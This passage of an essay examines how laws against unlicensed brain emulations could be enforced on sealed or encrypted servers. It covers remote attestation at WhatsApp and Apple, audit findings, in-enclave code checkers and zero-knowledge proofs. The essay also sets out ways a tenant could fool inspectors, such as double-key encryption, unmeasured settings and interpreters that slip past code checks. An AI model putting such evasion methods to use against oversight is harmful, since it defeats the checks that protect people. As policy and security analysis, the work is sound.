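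Spivack's *Beyond the Abstraction Fallacy* describes Lerchner's argument that computation depends on consciousness. Lerchner holds that a computer contains only continuous physical changes, which become symbols only when a conscious "mapmaker" divides them into categories. On this view, computation requires a mind that already exists, so it can't be what produces minds. FHE is a good example for this argument because nobody without the key can find a simulated brain in the server's numbers. A defender of conscious computers would reply that the server goes through the same steps whether or not anyone interprets them.

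Wegloop and Vach base their argument in *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated* on FHE itself. They use a simplified scheme in which the key is a prime number and the message is the remainder when the encrypted number is divided by the key. The number 6 decrypts to 0 with the key 3 but to 1 with the key 5, while 16 decrypts to 1 with either key. Multiplying 6 by 16 gives 96, which decrypts to 0 with the key 3 and 1 with the key 5, the correct product of the decrypted messages in each case.

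One file can therefore encrypt two inputs to an emulation, such as a video of someone asking its name and a video of a cat playing with yarn. After a single run, one key reveals the reaction to the question and the other the reaction to the cat. If identical behaviour meant identical experience, the same run would have to be both experiences. Wegloop and Vach regard this as a contradiction and conclude that a computer cannot reproduce a particular person's experiences, though it might have experiences of some other kind.

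It seems simpler to say that the server is running two emulations at once. CKKS already does thousands of sums in one operation, and nobody finds that contradictory. Wegloop and Vach consider a similar reply and argue that it would attribute experiences to too many things. If a process has every experience someone could interpret it as simulating, even a shaking box of sand would have a great many, because one could pick out grains whose movements happened to match an emulation's output. But one can find that match only afterwards, and it would probably fail if the emulation had received a different input. Decrypting with either key gives the right answers for any input, so one can accept two minds in the server without accepting any in the sand.

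### What a ban could forbid

If an encrypted computation can be conscious, the experience happens on the host's machine, and the host is running a mind whether or not it knows. But serious crimes usually require intention, knowledge or recklessness. Lawmakers could fairly hold a host to a ban on human brain emulators, since a host normally knows when it is running one. Punishing a host for torture it had no means of discovering would be much harder to justify.

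A host that cannot read the data may still be able to change it. A comment on *ethics and anthropics of homomorphically encrypted* points out that a computer running FHE needs the circuit and the public key, which allows some deliberate analysis and modification. Lawmakers could therefore require hosts to add a safeguard to the emulator. It might check the encrypted brain for signs of extreme pain and, if there were any, put the emulated person to sleep, without the host ever learning whether this had happened. Even a crude test for suffering might help some victims.

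If experience depended on decryption, the host would only be preparing the material for an offence that took place on the tenant's computer, perhaps years later in another country. A tenant who lost the key would never harm anyone. Police who decrypted a seized emulation to look for a victim might cause the suffering themselves.

If experience requires only that the key still exists, anyone could make the victim unconscious by destroying the last copy of the key, however far away it was. The arguments from memory and distance count against both views. A law should therefore treat the encrypted run as the act, and the offence as occurring where and when the run does.

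Double encryption could also mislead an inspector. A tenant might prepare a run that decrypted to a contented life with one key and to torture with another, and hand over only the first key. Wegloop and Vach's scheme is too simple to be secure, but it shows that more than one key can decrypt the same ciphertext to a sensible result.

Lawmakers could avoid deciding which computations are conscious by forbidding unlicensed emulations of scanned human brains, encrypted or not. Britain did something similar for animals when it included crabs, lobsters and octopuses in its Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022, although nobody can observe their experiences directly. If Searle was right, a ban on emulations would protect nobody and might prevent useful research. But even Wegloop and Vach, who think computers can't reproduce human experience, suggest it may sometimes be best to treat simulated people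 as if they had ordinary human feelings. They warn that people are too ready to believe that whatever benefits them causes no suffering, and give the treatment of animals as an example.

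## WhatsApp and Apple servers that prove which software they run

A law that licensed some brain emulators and banned the rest would be easy to break on a sealed machine unless inspectors could find out which program it was running. They could do this with remote attestation. WhatsApp and Apple already use it so that people with no access to their servers, and no particular reason to trust the companies, can check which software is running.

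WhatsApp encrypts messages between its users' phones, so its owner, Meta, can't read them. This makes it hard to offer AI features such as summaries of unread messages, because the language models need more computing power than a phone has. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) announced a system in which the phone, with the user's permission, sends the messages to confidential virtual machines that run on AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Meta promises that neither it nor anyone else can read them there. Apple had made a similar promise in 2024 for Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone and first ran on servers built around Apple's own chips.

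Meta owns the servers and controls the software, so it is both host and tenant. Apple is also both in its own data centres, but only a tenant on the Google servers it now uses as well. The user is the outsider, whose phone has to decide whether to send private data to a remote server. An inspector looking for prohibited minds would be in much the same position, except that the data would belong to somebody else.

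### How a server produces the evidence

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025, last updated October 2026) describes the process from when a virtual machine boots. A small security processor inside the AMD chip hashes the first software loaded into the machine's memory: the firmware, the core of the operating system, its start-up options and a set of start-up files. This hash, called the launch measurement, would change completely if a single character of the software changed, and nobody knows a practical way to write a different program with the same hash.

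The start-up files, rather than the security processor, check the main file system. They contain its expected hash and check the file system against it before continuing. If Meta altered the main file system, it would also have to alter the expected hash, which would change the launch measurement. The attestation agent, a program in the main file system, checks the application, which the host supplies separately, and adds the application's hash to the evidence.

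When a phone connects, it sends a random number, called a nonce. The agent creates a new pair of keys, one public and one secret, and gathers the nonce and other evidence into a bundle. It then requests a report from the security processor. The report contains the launch measurement, the versions of the chip's firmware, and hashes of the new public key and the bundle. The security processor signs the report with a key unique to the chip.

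Without the nonce, someone who broke into a sealed machine once could save its report and present it to phones indefinitely. Without the public key, a dishonest host could pass on a genuine report from a sealed machine while sending the messages to an ordinary one. The matching secret key stays inside the sealed machine, so only that machine can read what the phone sends.

A tenant who left out the attestation agent would produce no such evidence, so a law that relied on attestation would have to require it of anyone using a sealed machine.

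### How a phone checks it

A signature is useful only if the phone knows that the signing key belongs to a real AMD processor. AMD's root key certifies an intermediate key, which certifies the key of each chip. WhatsApp's app includes the public half of the root key, so the phone can check each signature in turn. The app also has a built-in minimum firmware version, because older versions may have known flaws. These checks assume that AMD has kept its keys safe and that nobody has taken the chip apart.

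The phone has now verified that an AMD chip recorded a certain hash, but it still has to connect that hash to software that somebody can examine. Before using a release, Meta submits its hash to a public log. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, keeps the log and signs each entry. The server sends this signature to the phone with the rest of the evidence. The phone closes the connection if the signature is missing or too old, or if Meta has withdrawn the release. Meta publishes a new list of withdrawn releases every three hours, and each list expires after a day.

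The phone sends messages only after these checks. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a slightly different method. The phone encrypts its request, then encrypts the key to that request so that only servers with publicly logged software can recover it. A server running any other software might receive the request but couldn't read it.

Releasing keys this way could also protect an emulated person. A guardian could hold the only key to the person's encrypted brain scan and release it only to a machine that had proved it was running an approved emulator. A thief who stole the encrypted scan could not run it. The protection would fail if an unencrypted copy existed elsewhere, or if someone extracted the scan from a machine that had received the key.

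Both services also hide who is asking while they choose a server. An outside company forwards the phone's request without the phone's internet address, and the phone uses an anonymous token to show that it belongs to a genuine customer. This makes it difficult for an insider to break into one server and steer a chosen person's data to it. Once WhatsApp's service has chosen a server, some requests go there directly, which may reveal the phone's address to Meta. Hiding the sender would help inspectors too, because a host that can't tell inspectors from customers can't set aside a compliant server just for inspections. But an emulation might have only one customer, or none, so inspectors couldn't hide among customers.

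### Combining reports from several chips

AMD's report does not cover the GPU, so the virtual machine requests a separate signed report from the H100 while booting and compares it with reference values from NVIDIA. If they don't match, the virtual machine shuts down. The phone doesn't have to check the GPU's report because it has already verified that the virtual machine is running software that does.

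Meta uses the same idea to link several machines. The phone connects to a coordinating machine, which sends the text on to other sealed machines that run the language models, but only after each has supplied an attestation. By checking the coordinator's software, the phone gets some assurance about all the machines behind it.

An emulation spread over hundreds of GPUs could use an approved coordinator that exchanges signals only with machines that pass its checks. An inspector would then need to verify only the coordinator. The proof would not cover machines that the coordinator never contacted, even those in the same rack.

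In June 2026 Apple announced that it would run its most demanding AI requests on Google Cloud, using Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, any component that could leak user data if compromised must have its software attested through at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. To forge an attestation, an attacker would presumably have to defeat all of these roots of trust.

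### Finding out what a hash refers to

A hash only identifies a program, so an inspector would still have to obtain the program and find someone to read it.

Programmers write source code, which other programmers can read. A compiler turns it into a binary, which computers can run but people find much harder to follow. The hardware measures the binary, so publishing the source code is not enough, because a company could publish harmless source code and run a binary compiled from different code.

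The solution is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the published source code with the same tools gets an identical binary, and so the same hash. This takes deliberate effort, because build tools often record details such as the date or a folder name in the binary, and any difference changes the hash.

Neither company has gone this far for its whole system. Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to audit Private Processing. Hess, Hussain and colleagues reported in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (2025) that outsiders could not rebuild its virtual machines from public source code. Meta then switched the machines that run the language models to open-source software and began recording the exact version of every component. This made it easier for Meta to check its own builds, but outsiders still couldn't reproduce a complete image. Apple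 publishes the binaries of every release but only some of the security-critical source code. Researchers can study the binaries directly, but this is slow.

Delays in publication make outside inspection harder. Meta releases a new base image about once a week, and each one expires within weeks. If a release contains a security fix that other companies want kept secret for the moment, Meta may withhold the binary, typically for up to 90 days. Apple also allows itself up to 90 days. A release could therefore handle users' data and expire before any outsider had seen it.

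The log would still make cheating risky, since the hash stays on record and researchers can ask for the missing binary. That is a reasonable deterrent for a company with a reputation to protect, but discovering three months later that a server had been running a torture program would do little to help the victim. A regulator could instead use an allow-list, so that servers run only software somebody has already examined. This would delay security fixes, so the regulator would need a way to approve urgent ones within hours.

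The protection also depends on whether outsiders can detect changes to the log. Apple says that nobody can remove a release from its log without detection. Meta describes Cloudflare's log as simple, without a Merkle tree, a structure that combines the hashes of all the entries so that outsiders can detect later changes. Hess and colleagues point out that WhatsApp's users have to trust Cloudflare to be honest. Meta replied that two separate companies would have to collude to cheat, and that future versions will rely on cryptographic checks instead.

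Meta logs the hashes of its language models and of the standing instructions it gives them, but shows the models and instructions themselves only to outside auditors who have signed confidentiality agreements. A phone can therefore confirm that a server is using a logged model, but not how the model behaves.

Much of an emulation would probably fall into this private category, because the emulated person is data that the emulator program processes. The log could still include a hash of the original brain scan, and the inspector could check that hash against a register of people who had consented.

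### What the auditors found

Trail of Bits audited the service in February 2025, before it launched. Six consultants spent a combined 12 weeks on the audit: two on the design, six on the infrastructure and four on the code. They had the source code and access to working machines, and they looked for ways Meta's own employees might defeat the protections. They did not attempt physical attacks or review AMD's or NVIDIA's firmware.

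They found 28 problems. Eleven concerned cryptography, six the exposure of data and six the failure to validate data properly. The other five involved configuration, missing security updates and testing. After reviewing Meta's fixes, Hess and colleagues gave these totals:

| Outcome | High severity | Medium severity | Low severity | For information only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
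| Partly fixed | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Not fixed | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| All problems found | 8 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

Two of the serious problems arose because the virtual machine accepted information from the host that the measurement did not cover, so the attestation would still have looked valid during an attack. An insider could have used a settings file to make the approved software load hostile code. A false description of the machine's hardware could have given the host access to protected memory.

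Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) concludes that developers must measure everything a sealed machine loads or treat anything they leave unmeasured as potentially hostile. Meta used both approaches. Its software now accepts only certain settings and restricts their values, and the launch measurement covers the hardware description.

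An emulator would have many settings, perhaps including one for the strength of pain signals. If a tenant could change that setting without affecting the measurement, an inspector would see the hash of a licensed emulator even if the emulated person was in agony. The developers would have to put such settings in the measured files or make the emulator reject dangerous values.

Four other serious problems were failures to check evidence properly. The phones didn't require a nonce in the report. They also accepted the version number that the firmware reported, although AMD's certificate contains one that hacked firmware can't forge. The machines that ran the language models didn't verify the GPU's report, and nothing checked that a log entry was for the right kind of software. Meta fixed all four problems.

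Meta only partly fixed the last two problems. The images were hard to rebuild, and the phones would accept a genuine AMD chip anywhere in the world, including one an attacker had taken home to tamper with. Meta now logs the certificates of the chips it uses, but outsiders can't tell from the log whether a chip is intact.

Meta also commissioned an audit from another security firm, NCC Group, which published its results in *Public Report* (2025). heise online's *Writing Help* counts 21 findings in that audit, which brings the total to 49, though some may describe the same problem.

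Trail of Bits attributes the problems to mistakes in building and deploying the system and thinks TEEs can protect private AI features if developers take enough care. Meta paid for the audit, but Trail of Bits doesn't seem to have held back, since it published eight serious flaws in Meta's product. The findings are less reassuring about a dishonest tenant. Meta was presumably trying to close every gap, but a tenant hiding a prohibited mind might leave one open on purpose and call it a mistake if an auditor noticed.

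### What happens after the launch

The chip measures the virtual machine's software at launch, and that measurement stays the same for as long as the machine runs. A phone that connects six hours after launch gets a new report containing the phone's nonce, but the measurement in that report is six hours old. The nonce shows only that the report is recent. If an attacker has used a bug to take over the machine since launch, the measurement won't reveal it.

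Private Cloud Compute has also had at least one serious flaw. Belfiore (2026) reports in *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* that Apple paid the security researcher Drinor Selmanaj $150,000 for finding it. A faulty check during a server's start-up let Selmanaj write files with the highest level of access, then divert data connected with users' AI requests to another machine.

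Apple and Meta both try to make their software hard to change once it is running. Apple's servers can run only code from a signed list that nobody can alter while the server is on. They have no remote login and can't compile new code. Meta's virtual machines load their application only at boot, so loading a different version requires a restart. Meta also restarts them regularly, which should remove any intruder's code that exists only in memory.

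But a program can behave differently without any change to its code. Apple's security guide has an appendix on services whose settings Apple's operators can update while a server is running, according to a table of contents reproduced by ConductAtlas. Ordinary inputs also change what a program does. The same language model can write a love letter or a threat, depending on the prompt, and the same emulator could give someone a pleasant or terrible afternoon.

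Restarting would also be harder with an emulation. WhatsApp's servers keep nothing between requests, so they lose nothing when they restart, but an emulator would have to save the person's memories and load them again. Because of the new memories, the saved file wouldn't match any published hash. The emulator could instead sign each file along with the hash of the previous one, creating a chain back to the licensed scan. This would expose an attempt to substitute another person, provided that nobody had tampered with the emulator before it signed.

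Continuous attestation, the subject of a 2026 draft from the American research organisation MITRE, means checking a machine repeatedly while it runs. Asking an AMD chip for more reports is not enough, because each would contain the same launch measurement. Something has to take new measurements, and Intel's TDX has registers for recording them. Software inside the virtual machine can hash each program before running it and add the hash to a register. The register combines each new hash with those already there, so nobody can remove an entry without restarting the machine.

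An intruder who took control could stop adding hashes but couldn't erase the earlier ones. Running a new program to get in would probably leave a record, but an attack that only altered the memory of an approved program might not. Measurements like these can provide evidence of which programs have started since launch, as well as which software was present at launch, but not of what those programs did.

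For that, an inspector would need the approved software to keep records. Meta's virtual machines can send out only certain log messages, and the rules for filtering them are part of the measured software, so researchers can find out what the machines can reveal. The machines also report general figures such as processor use and GPU temperature. An approved emulator might report how many copies of a person it was running and how fast, without revealing what any of them were thinking.

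The sealed system might even be able to check how the emulated person is treated. WhatsApp's service has a separate sealed machine that checks the language model's answers, and Meta designed the system so that the company can't infer the results from the amount of traffic. An emulator's developers could add a program that looks for signs of distress. Unlike Meta's checks, this program would have to alert someone outside when it found them, and nobody yet knows how to recognise suffering reliably in an emulated brain.

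### The two services in late 2026

WhatsApp users can have their phones keep records of their sessions, including the server's attestation report, the AMD certificates and Cloudflare's signature. They can give these records to a researcher, who can check that the server had loaded a logged release. The records also contain the user's messages, so an innocent person would have to give up some privacy to share a full record.

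The companies disclose different amounts about their software:

| | WhatsApp Private Processing | Apple Private Cloud Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers in the system | AMD and NVIDIA | Apple in its own data centres; Intel, NVIDIA and Google on Google Cloud |
| Hashes of releases | In a log kept by Cloudflare | In a public log |
| Binaries | Available to eligible researchers | Available to anyone |
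| Source code | Public for some components | Public for some security-critical parts |
| Longest usual delay before publication | 90 days, for some security fixes | 90 days |

Meta has been expanding the uses of its service. The October 2026 version of its overview covers calls and media as well as text, and PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp incognito chat puts AI conversations in a black box* describes private AI chats that run on the same system. Hess and colleagues had urged Meta to let researchers run the virtual machines themselves, and a June 2026 conference talk by Meta's Hui (2026) listed a "Virtual Research Environment" among its topics.

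The AI can now search the web for recent information. For each prompt, it can send up to five queries out of the sealed machine in readable form, each up to 100 characters long. Users can see the queries and turn the feature off. Attestation can't stop approved software from releasing data, so the protection depends on what that software does.

In June, Apple described its Google Cloud version as a preview that would gain its full protections over the summer, and promised an updated security guide later in the year. NVIDIA says the servers use its Blackwell GPUs. InfoQ (2026) reports that Apple is keeping its own servers running alongside them and has not disclosed how much capacity it is renting or in which regions.

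Apple also relies on conventional auditing. For Apple's *SOC 3* (2026), the accounting firm Ernst & Young examined the company's claims about how it controlled the setup of Private Cloud Compute servers in the year to April 2026. A phone can check a signature, but it can't check what happened to the server before Apple switched it on.

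## Checking secret code inside a sealed machine

A hash is useful to inspectors only if somebody has examined the software it identifies, but a tenant may have good reasons to keep that software secret. A company that had spent years developing a fast brain emulator would not want to publish the code or show it to a host that sold a rival product. It might, however, let another program read the code inside the sealed machine and report only whether the code obeys the rules.

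*EnGarde* (Nguyen and Ganapathy, 2017) describes a prototype that checks secret code inside a sealed machine. It uses Intel's SGX, an older kind of TEE that seals part of a single program, called an enclave, rather than a whole virtual machine. Nguyen and Ganapathy were concerned with ordinary misuse, such as a tenant using the host's servers to control a network of hijacked computers. The host and tenant could instead show the code to an outside expert, but they might not agree on one, and a government could order the expert to hand the code over.

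### How EnGarde reads the code

The process has seven steps:

1. The host and the tenant agree on the rules. Both can read EnGarde's own code, including the module that applies each rule.
2. The host creates a new enclave with EnGarde inside it.
3. The tenant uses remote attestation to confirm that the enclave contains the agreed version of EnGarde.
4. EnGarde generates a pair of keys and sends the public one to the tenant, who uses it to send back a secret key for encrypting the program.
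5. The tenant sends the program in encrypted blocks. EnGarde decrypts them inside the enclave and converts the binary into a list of processor instructions.
6. EnGarde applies the rules to the list. If the program breaks one, EnGarde refuses to load it and notifies the host.
7. If the program passes, EnGarde tells the host so and identifies the pages of memory that contain code. The host makes those pages impossible to alter, makes the remaining pages impossible to execute, and blocks any additions to the enclave.

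The last step stops a tenant from replacing a harmless program after it passes the check. The program then runs at full speed, because EnGarde does no further work.

The host learns only the result of the check and the addresses of the program's code pages. If the host falsely claims that a program failed, the tenant will notice, since the tenant can run the same check itself. But each yes-or-no result reveals something about the code, and a host that could impose any rules it liked might use 20 of them to ask 20 questions, so the tenant has to be able to refuse a rule.

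A law against prohibited minds would need an inspector to set the rules and receive the attestation report. Otherwise, a host and tenant could agree on a rule that every program passes.

### Three rules and their cost

Nguyen and Ganapathy tested three rules. The first required programs to use version 1.0.5 of musl-libc, a standard library. EnGarde found each function the program called directly, hashed its instructions and compared the hash with that of the genuine function. A host might want such a rule to keep out old versions with known security flaws.

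The second rule required each function to store a guard value when it starts and check it before finishing, a common defence against hackers. If the value has changed, something has overwritten the memory around it. For the third rule, EnGarde looked for instructions before each call whose destination the program works out while running, which restrict that destination to an approved list.

The largest program they tested was Nginx, a widely used web server:

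| Step for Nginx | Processor cycles | Time at 3.5 GHz |
|---|---|---|
| Converting 262,228 instructions | 694 million | 0.20 s |
| Checking the library | 1,307 million | 0.37 s |
| Checking the guard values | 714 million | 0.20 s |
| Checking the calls | 21 million | 0.006 s |

Even if EnGarde applied all three rules, it would delay the start by less than a second, which would hardly matter to someone running an emulation for months. But these times are estimates, because Nguyen and Ganapathy ran EnGarde on OpenSGX, software that imitates SGX, and assumed that each special SGX instruction would take 10,000 cycles. They also needed a memory-page protection feature that Intel's processors did not yet have.

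The tenant has to cooperate too. EnGarde rejects memory pages that mix code and data, and assumes nobody has scrambled the code to make it hard to analyse. It also rejects programs without a symbol table, which lists the name and address of every function. Companies often remove this table from software they sell.

EnGarde checks CPU instructions, but a large emulation would probably run mostly on GPUs, which use different instructions. Someone would have to write a checker for GPU code as well.

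To adapt the library rule for emulators, the inspector could license a simulation library and let developers write their own secret software around it. A checker like EnGarde would confirm that the library was genuine, but confirming that the secret software didn't contain a second, unlicensed simulator would be much harder.

### Checks that continue while the program runs

EnGarde inspects a program once, before it starts. *Practical and Efficient in-Enclave Verification of Privacy Compliance* (Liu, Wang and colleagues) presents DEFLECTION, a system that also enforces rules while the program runs. It is meant for people who send private data to a company whose program is secret. For example, a patient might want to use a company's health-analysis program without letting the company see their medical records.

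The idea comes from proof-carrying code, in which a developer supplies a program with a mathematical proof that it is safe. Checking a proof is usually easier than finding one. But an early version of the work, *Confidential Attestation* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2020), notes that such proofs can be a thousand times longer than the program. It adds that the usual methods struggle with programs of more than 10,000 instructions; the web server Nginx has 26 times that many.

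DEFLECTION has the developer's compiler insert checks into the program. Before each instruction that writes to memory, the compiler adds a few instructions that compare the destination with the enclave's upper and lower limits. The program stops if the destination is outside those limits. Other checks prevent the program from changing its own code or jumping to an unapproved address.

Nobody has to trust the compiler, because a small verifier inside the enclave examines the finished binary to confirm that every check is present and that no jump can skip one. It rejects any program that fails. Liu and colleagues wrote only about 2,000 lines of code for the enclave, though they also use parts of existing libraries. EnGarde has around 450,000 lines including its libraries, and a flaw in any of them might let a dishonest tenant pass inspection.

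On a real SGX processor, the inserted checks slowed a set of standard test programs by about 10% on average. Adding a defence that stops the program if the host interrupts it suspiciously often raised the average slowdown to about 20%. But with all the protections on, one test slowed by only 5% and another by 40%.

DEFLECTION also controls what enters and leaves the enclave. In an example from the 2020 version, a drug company runs a secret program on a hospital's records to look for trial patients. The hospital can limit the answer to a single bit that shows only whether suitable patients exist.

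An emulator could similarly have a few extra instructions inserted to check that each signal's strength is within a legal limit before it reaches the emulated brain. The verifier would then only have to find those instructions, which is much easier than predicting everything a tenant might do to the emulated person.

This might be difficult in practice because an emulation would run many threads at once, and one thread could change a value just after another had checked it. Liu and colleagues suggest preventing this by keeping the important values in the processor's registers, where other threads can't reach them.

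DEFLECTION is designed to stop data leaks. The 2020 version states that it does not inspect the program's purpose, so a torture program that kept its victim's data private would pass.

### Proving something about a secret program

A tenant could also use a zero-knowledge proof, which would not require a trusted chip for the check itself. The tenant would analyse the program on its own computer and send the inspector a proof of the result. The inspector could verify the result without seeing the program.

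*Zero Knowledge Static Program Analysis* (Fang, Darais and colleagues, 2021) develops proofs of this kind for several standard analyses. For a 2,000-line program, proving which parts of the code can run after which took 1,738 seconds (about 29 minutes). The proof was 128 bytes long and took 1.4 milliseconds to check. A different type of proof, for another analysis of a 12,800-line program, took 406 seconds to produce, was 282 kilobytes long and took 66 seconds to check.

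The second analysis, taint analysis, marks data from a chosen source and traces where in the program that data could go. It might suit emulators well. A developer could mark every brain scan as untrusted until the program had checked the person's consent, then prove that no untrusted scan can reach the simulator. Nobody has tried this, and a real emulator might be much longer than the programs that Fang and colleagues tested.

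*Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to prove how a secret system behaves over time, for example that it never waits forever for a reply. Its faster method handles systems with up to about 2^21 (two million) states within two hours. Twenty-one neurons that could each only be on or off would have that many states, so the method is useless for checking a brain. It might work for a small controller that has to pause the emulation whenever the emulated person asks. If the tenant can't produce a proof, the system may still follow the rule, because the method may have failed.

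A checker may also find that a program breaks a rule. *ZK-ProVer* (Ke, Wei and colleagues, 2025) can prove this without disclosing the input that triggers the fault. Someone who discovered how to bypass an emulator's consent check could therefore convince a regulator that the flaw exists without teaching anyone else how to exploit it.

Proofs like Fang and colleagues' concern source code, but a server runs a compiled binary. In *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation*, Ron and Monperrus (2026) connect the two by running the compiler inside a system that proves its own calculations. The system produces the binary and a proof that the binary came from the claimed source. They tested it on 200 artificial programs and 52 files from two real encryption libraries.

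The inspector still needs evidence that the server is running that binary. Remote attestation is the practical way to get it, but it requires trusting the chip maker. The tenant could instead prove every step of the run in zero knowledge, but this would be far too slow for a human emulation. For now, zero-knowledge proofs could replace EnGarde's check of the code, but the inspector would still need a sealed machine to show which code was running.

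### What Rice's theorem rules out

One might object that Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953, makes all this hopeless. The theorem concerns properties of what programs do, such as whether a program ever outputs the number 7. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

No detector can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever run a brain emulation. A tenant could write a program that looks for a counterexample to an unproved mathematical conjecture and starts an emulation only if it finds one. To classify this program correctly, the detector would have to settle the conjecture. The tenant could substitute any other search that might never end, so a perfect detector could be used to determine whether any search would ever end. Alan Turing proved in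 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

Rice's theorem covers only properties of a program's input-output behavior. A lookup table could give the same outputs as an emulator without emulating anything, so the theorem does not directly apply to a ban on emulation. But the search example shows that a perfect detector is still impossible.

The theorem doesn't apply to properties of the code's text, and all three of EnGarde's rules check such properties. Checking whether a function matches a known hash or whether certain instructions come before a call takes a fixed amount of work.

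The theorem also assumes that a program can run forever with unlimited memory. *Program Unrolling by Abstract Interpretation for Probabilistic Proofs* (Cousot, 2021) explains that a program can be converted into a finite circuit if its runs have a known maximum length. In principle, somebody could then test every possible input, but this doesn't help much with large programs, since even one kilobyte of input has 2^8192 possible values.

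Most importantly, a checker doesn't have to decide every case. It can reject any program it can't clear, including the one with the mathematical conjecture. Software engineers already use tools that work like this. *Sound Abstract Nonexploitability Analysis* describes one that looks for errors an attacker could trigger. It sometimes raises false alarms, but any program it clears is mathematically guaranteed to have no such errors. Its developers tried it on 77 real programs of up to 4,188 lines.

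Yudkowsky proposed a similar test for minds in *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), out of concern that an advanced AI might predict people's behaviour by building models so detailed that the models were themselves people. The test may flag things that aren't people, but it must never clear something that is. Several such tests could be used together, since a program is safe to run if any one of them clears it. Yudkowsky admitted to having only trivial tests of this kind.

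Size might provide a crude test for human emulations. One might need 100 terabytes or more, so a tenant with one terabyte of memory and storage in total probably couldn't run it. The test would clear most small customers without anybody reading their code. But it would not rule out emulations of small animals, and someone might find a way to compress a human emulation.

Butnaru also points out that an inspector could commit the crime while testing for it. If the inspector's program ran a suspected torture simulation for a minute to see what happened, it would torture the victim for a minute. EnGarde avoids this because it reads the code without running it.

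A checker that refuses everything doubtful would burden lawful tenants. Suppose a host runs a million sealed programs, ten of which are prohibited minds. If the checker wrongly refused 1% of the rest, it would turn away about 10,000 lawful programs to stop those ten. Some tenants could fix the problem by compiling their programs differently. Others, such as neuroscientists with unusual simulations, might have to show their code to a human examiner or give up using sealed machines.

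An inspector has to choose which mistakes to accept:

| Method | What it allows | Most likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Anything it doesn't recognise as prohibited | Missing a new or disguised emulator |
| Strict checker | Code that it can show obeys the rules | Refusing lawful code that is hard to analyse |
| Allow-list | Code that somebody has already approved | Refusing lawful code that nobody has examined yet |

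A detector is reasonable for catching cryptocurrency miners, because missing one costs little money. It seems too weak for a serious crime, because a tenant can rewrite the emulator until it passes the detector. An allow-list is the safest of the three, and a strict checker could shorten the approval queue by clearing simple programs automatically.

### One emulator and two people

Even a perfect check of the code would miss some of the worst crimes. Suppose two tenants run the same licensed emulator on sealed machines. One has loaded a scan of Maria, who consented, and the other has loaded a scan stolen from Tom. Both machines would pass the check because their code is identical.

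| | Maria's machine | Tom's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the emulator | Approved | Identical, so also approved |
| EnGarde's result | Pass | Pass |
| Hash of the scan | The one Maria authorised | Not one that Tom authorised |
| Signed consent | Valid | None |
| Later inputs | Within the limits Maria accepted | Whatever the thief chooses |

The thief might have an ordinary commercial motive. *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes a scenario in which emulated workers cost $10 a year to run while wages are $100. Employers would be tempted to copy people secretly and torture the copies to make them work.

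Genetic research already has the same division between code and data. *NitroGene* describes a system that analyses people's genomes inside sealed machines on Amazon's cloud. The attestation includes hashes of the operating system and the application. Users then send their genomes, encrypted with the machine's public key. The hashes can show that the machine is running the right program, but they are the same whichever genome it receives.

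The law would therefore have to require the emulator to check the scan before running it. Each scan would come with a signed authorisation listing its hash, the approved emulator, the tenant's name, the permitted uses and an expiry date. The emulator would hash the scan, compare the result with the hash in the authorisation and verify the signature. Since this check would be part of the emulator's code, an inspector who had approved the emulator once could rely on the check for every tenant.

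The emulator also needs a way to check that the signing key belongs to the person in the scan. Otherwise, a thief with Tom's scan could easily create a new key and sign the form as "Tom". A clinic or public registry would have to confirm whose key it was. If scanning destroyed the brain, the person would have to sign beforehand, and the clinic would add the hash of the finished scan later.

Requiring consent works better than keeping a register of stolen scans. A thief could get past a register by changing the strength of one synapse, which would alter the hash but hardly affect the person. The same change would invalidate a signed authorisation, because the hashes would no longer match. The emulator would need a way to accept its own saved files, such as a signed chain leading back to the original scan.

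Companies have a milder version of this problem with customer data. Help Net Security's *Making the cloud prove it followed your privacy wishes* describes a sealed machine running a database that stores the owner's wishes with every record. Anyone who requests a record has to state a purpose, and if the owner has objected to that purpose, the system refuses the request and logs it. But this depends on people stating their purpose honestly, and someone who wanted to torture a mind would presumably claim to be doing research.

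The emulator would therefore also have to limit what a tenant can do with an authorised scan. Some limits are easy to code, such as capping the strength of pain signals, forbidding long periods without sensory input, and restricting how fast the emulation runs so that a tenant can't subject it to a century of solitary confinement in a weekend.

Words are much harder to restrict. A tenant could use a text channel that Maria needed for her work to tell her every morning that her children had died. Limits on the length or frequency of messages would not prevent this. A program that judged the messages might catch some of this abuse, but it would make mistakes, and Maria might not want it reading her conversations.

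A better rule might require the emulator to include a command that only Maria can use, which pauses the run and alerts a guardian outside. An inspector could check that the code includes this command without defining suffering. A tenant might try to edit her brain scan so that she never wanted to use the command, but the edited scan would no longer match the one she had authorised. A tenant could still frighten or deceive her into not using it, and an emulated infant or animal wouldn't know how to use it.

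### Programs that run other programs

All these rules assume that the emulator is code and the brain is data, but a tenant can turn the emulator into data too by using an interpreter. An interpreter is a program that reads another program and carries out its instructions. For example, a tenant could get the checker to approve a standard interpreter for the Python programming language, then give that interpreter an emulator written in Python.

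EnGarde's protection of memory pages would not stop a tenant from running an emulator through an interpreter. It prevents the tenant from adding new processor instructions, but the interpreter already contains all the instructions it needs, and the processor handles the emulator as text for the interpreter to read. DEFLECTION has the same weakness, because the checks it inserts would work correctly and still let the interpreter run the emulator. Liu and colleagues mention that other researchers have already run interpreters inside enclaves.

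Interpreting a program usually slows it down, but far less than FHE does. The tenant could reduce the slowdown by using the interpreter only to organise the work and leaving the heavy arithmetic to approved GPU libraries. Much of today's AI software runs this way.

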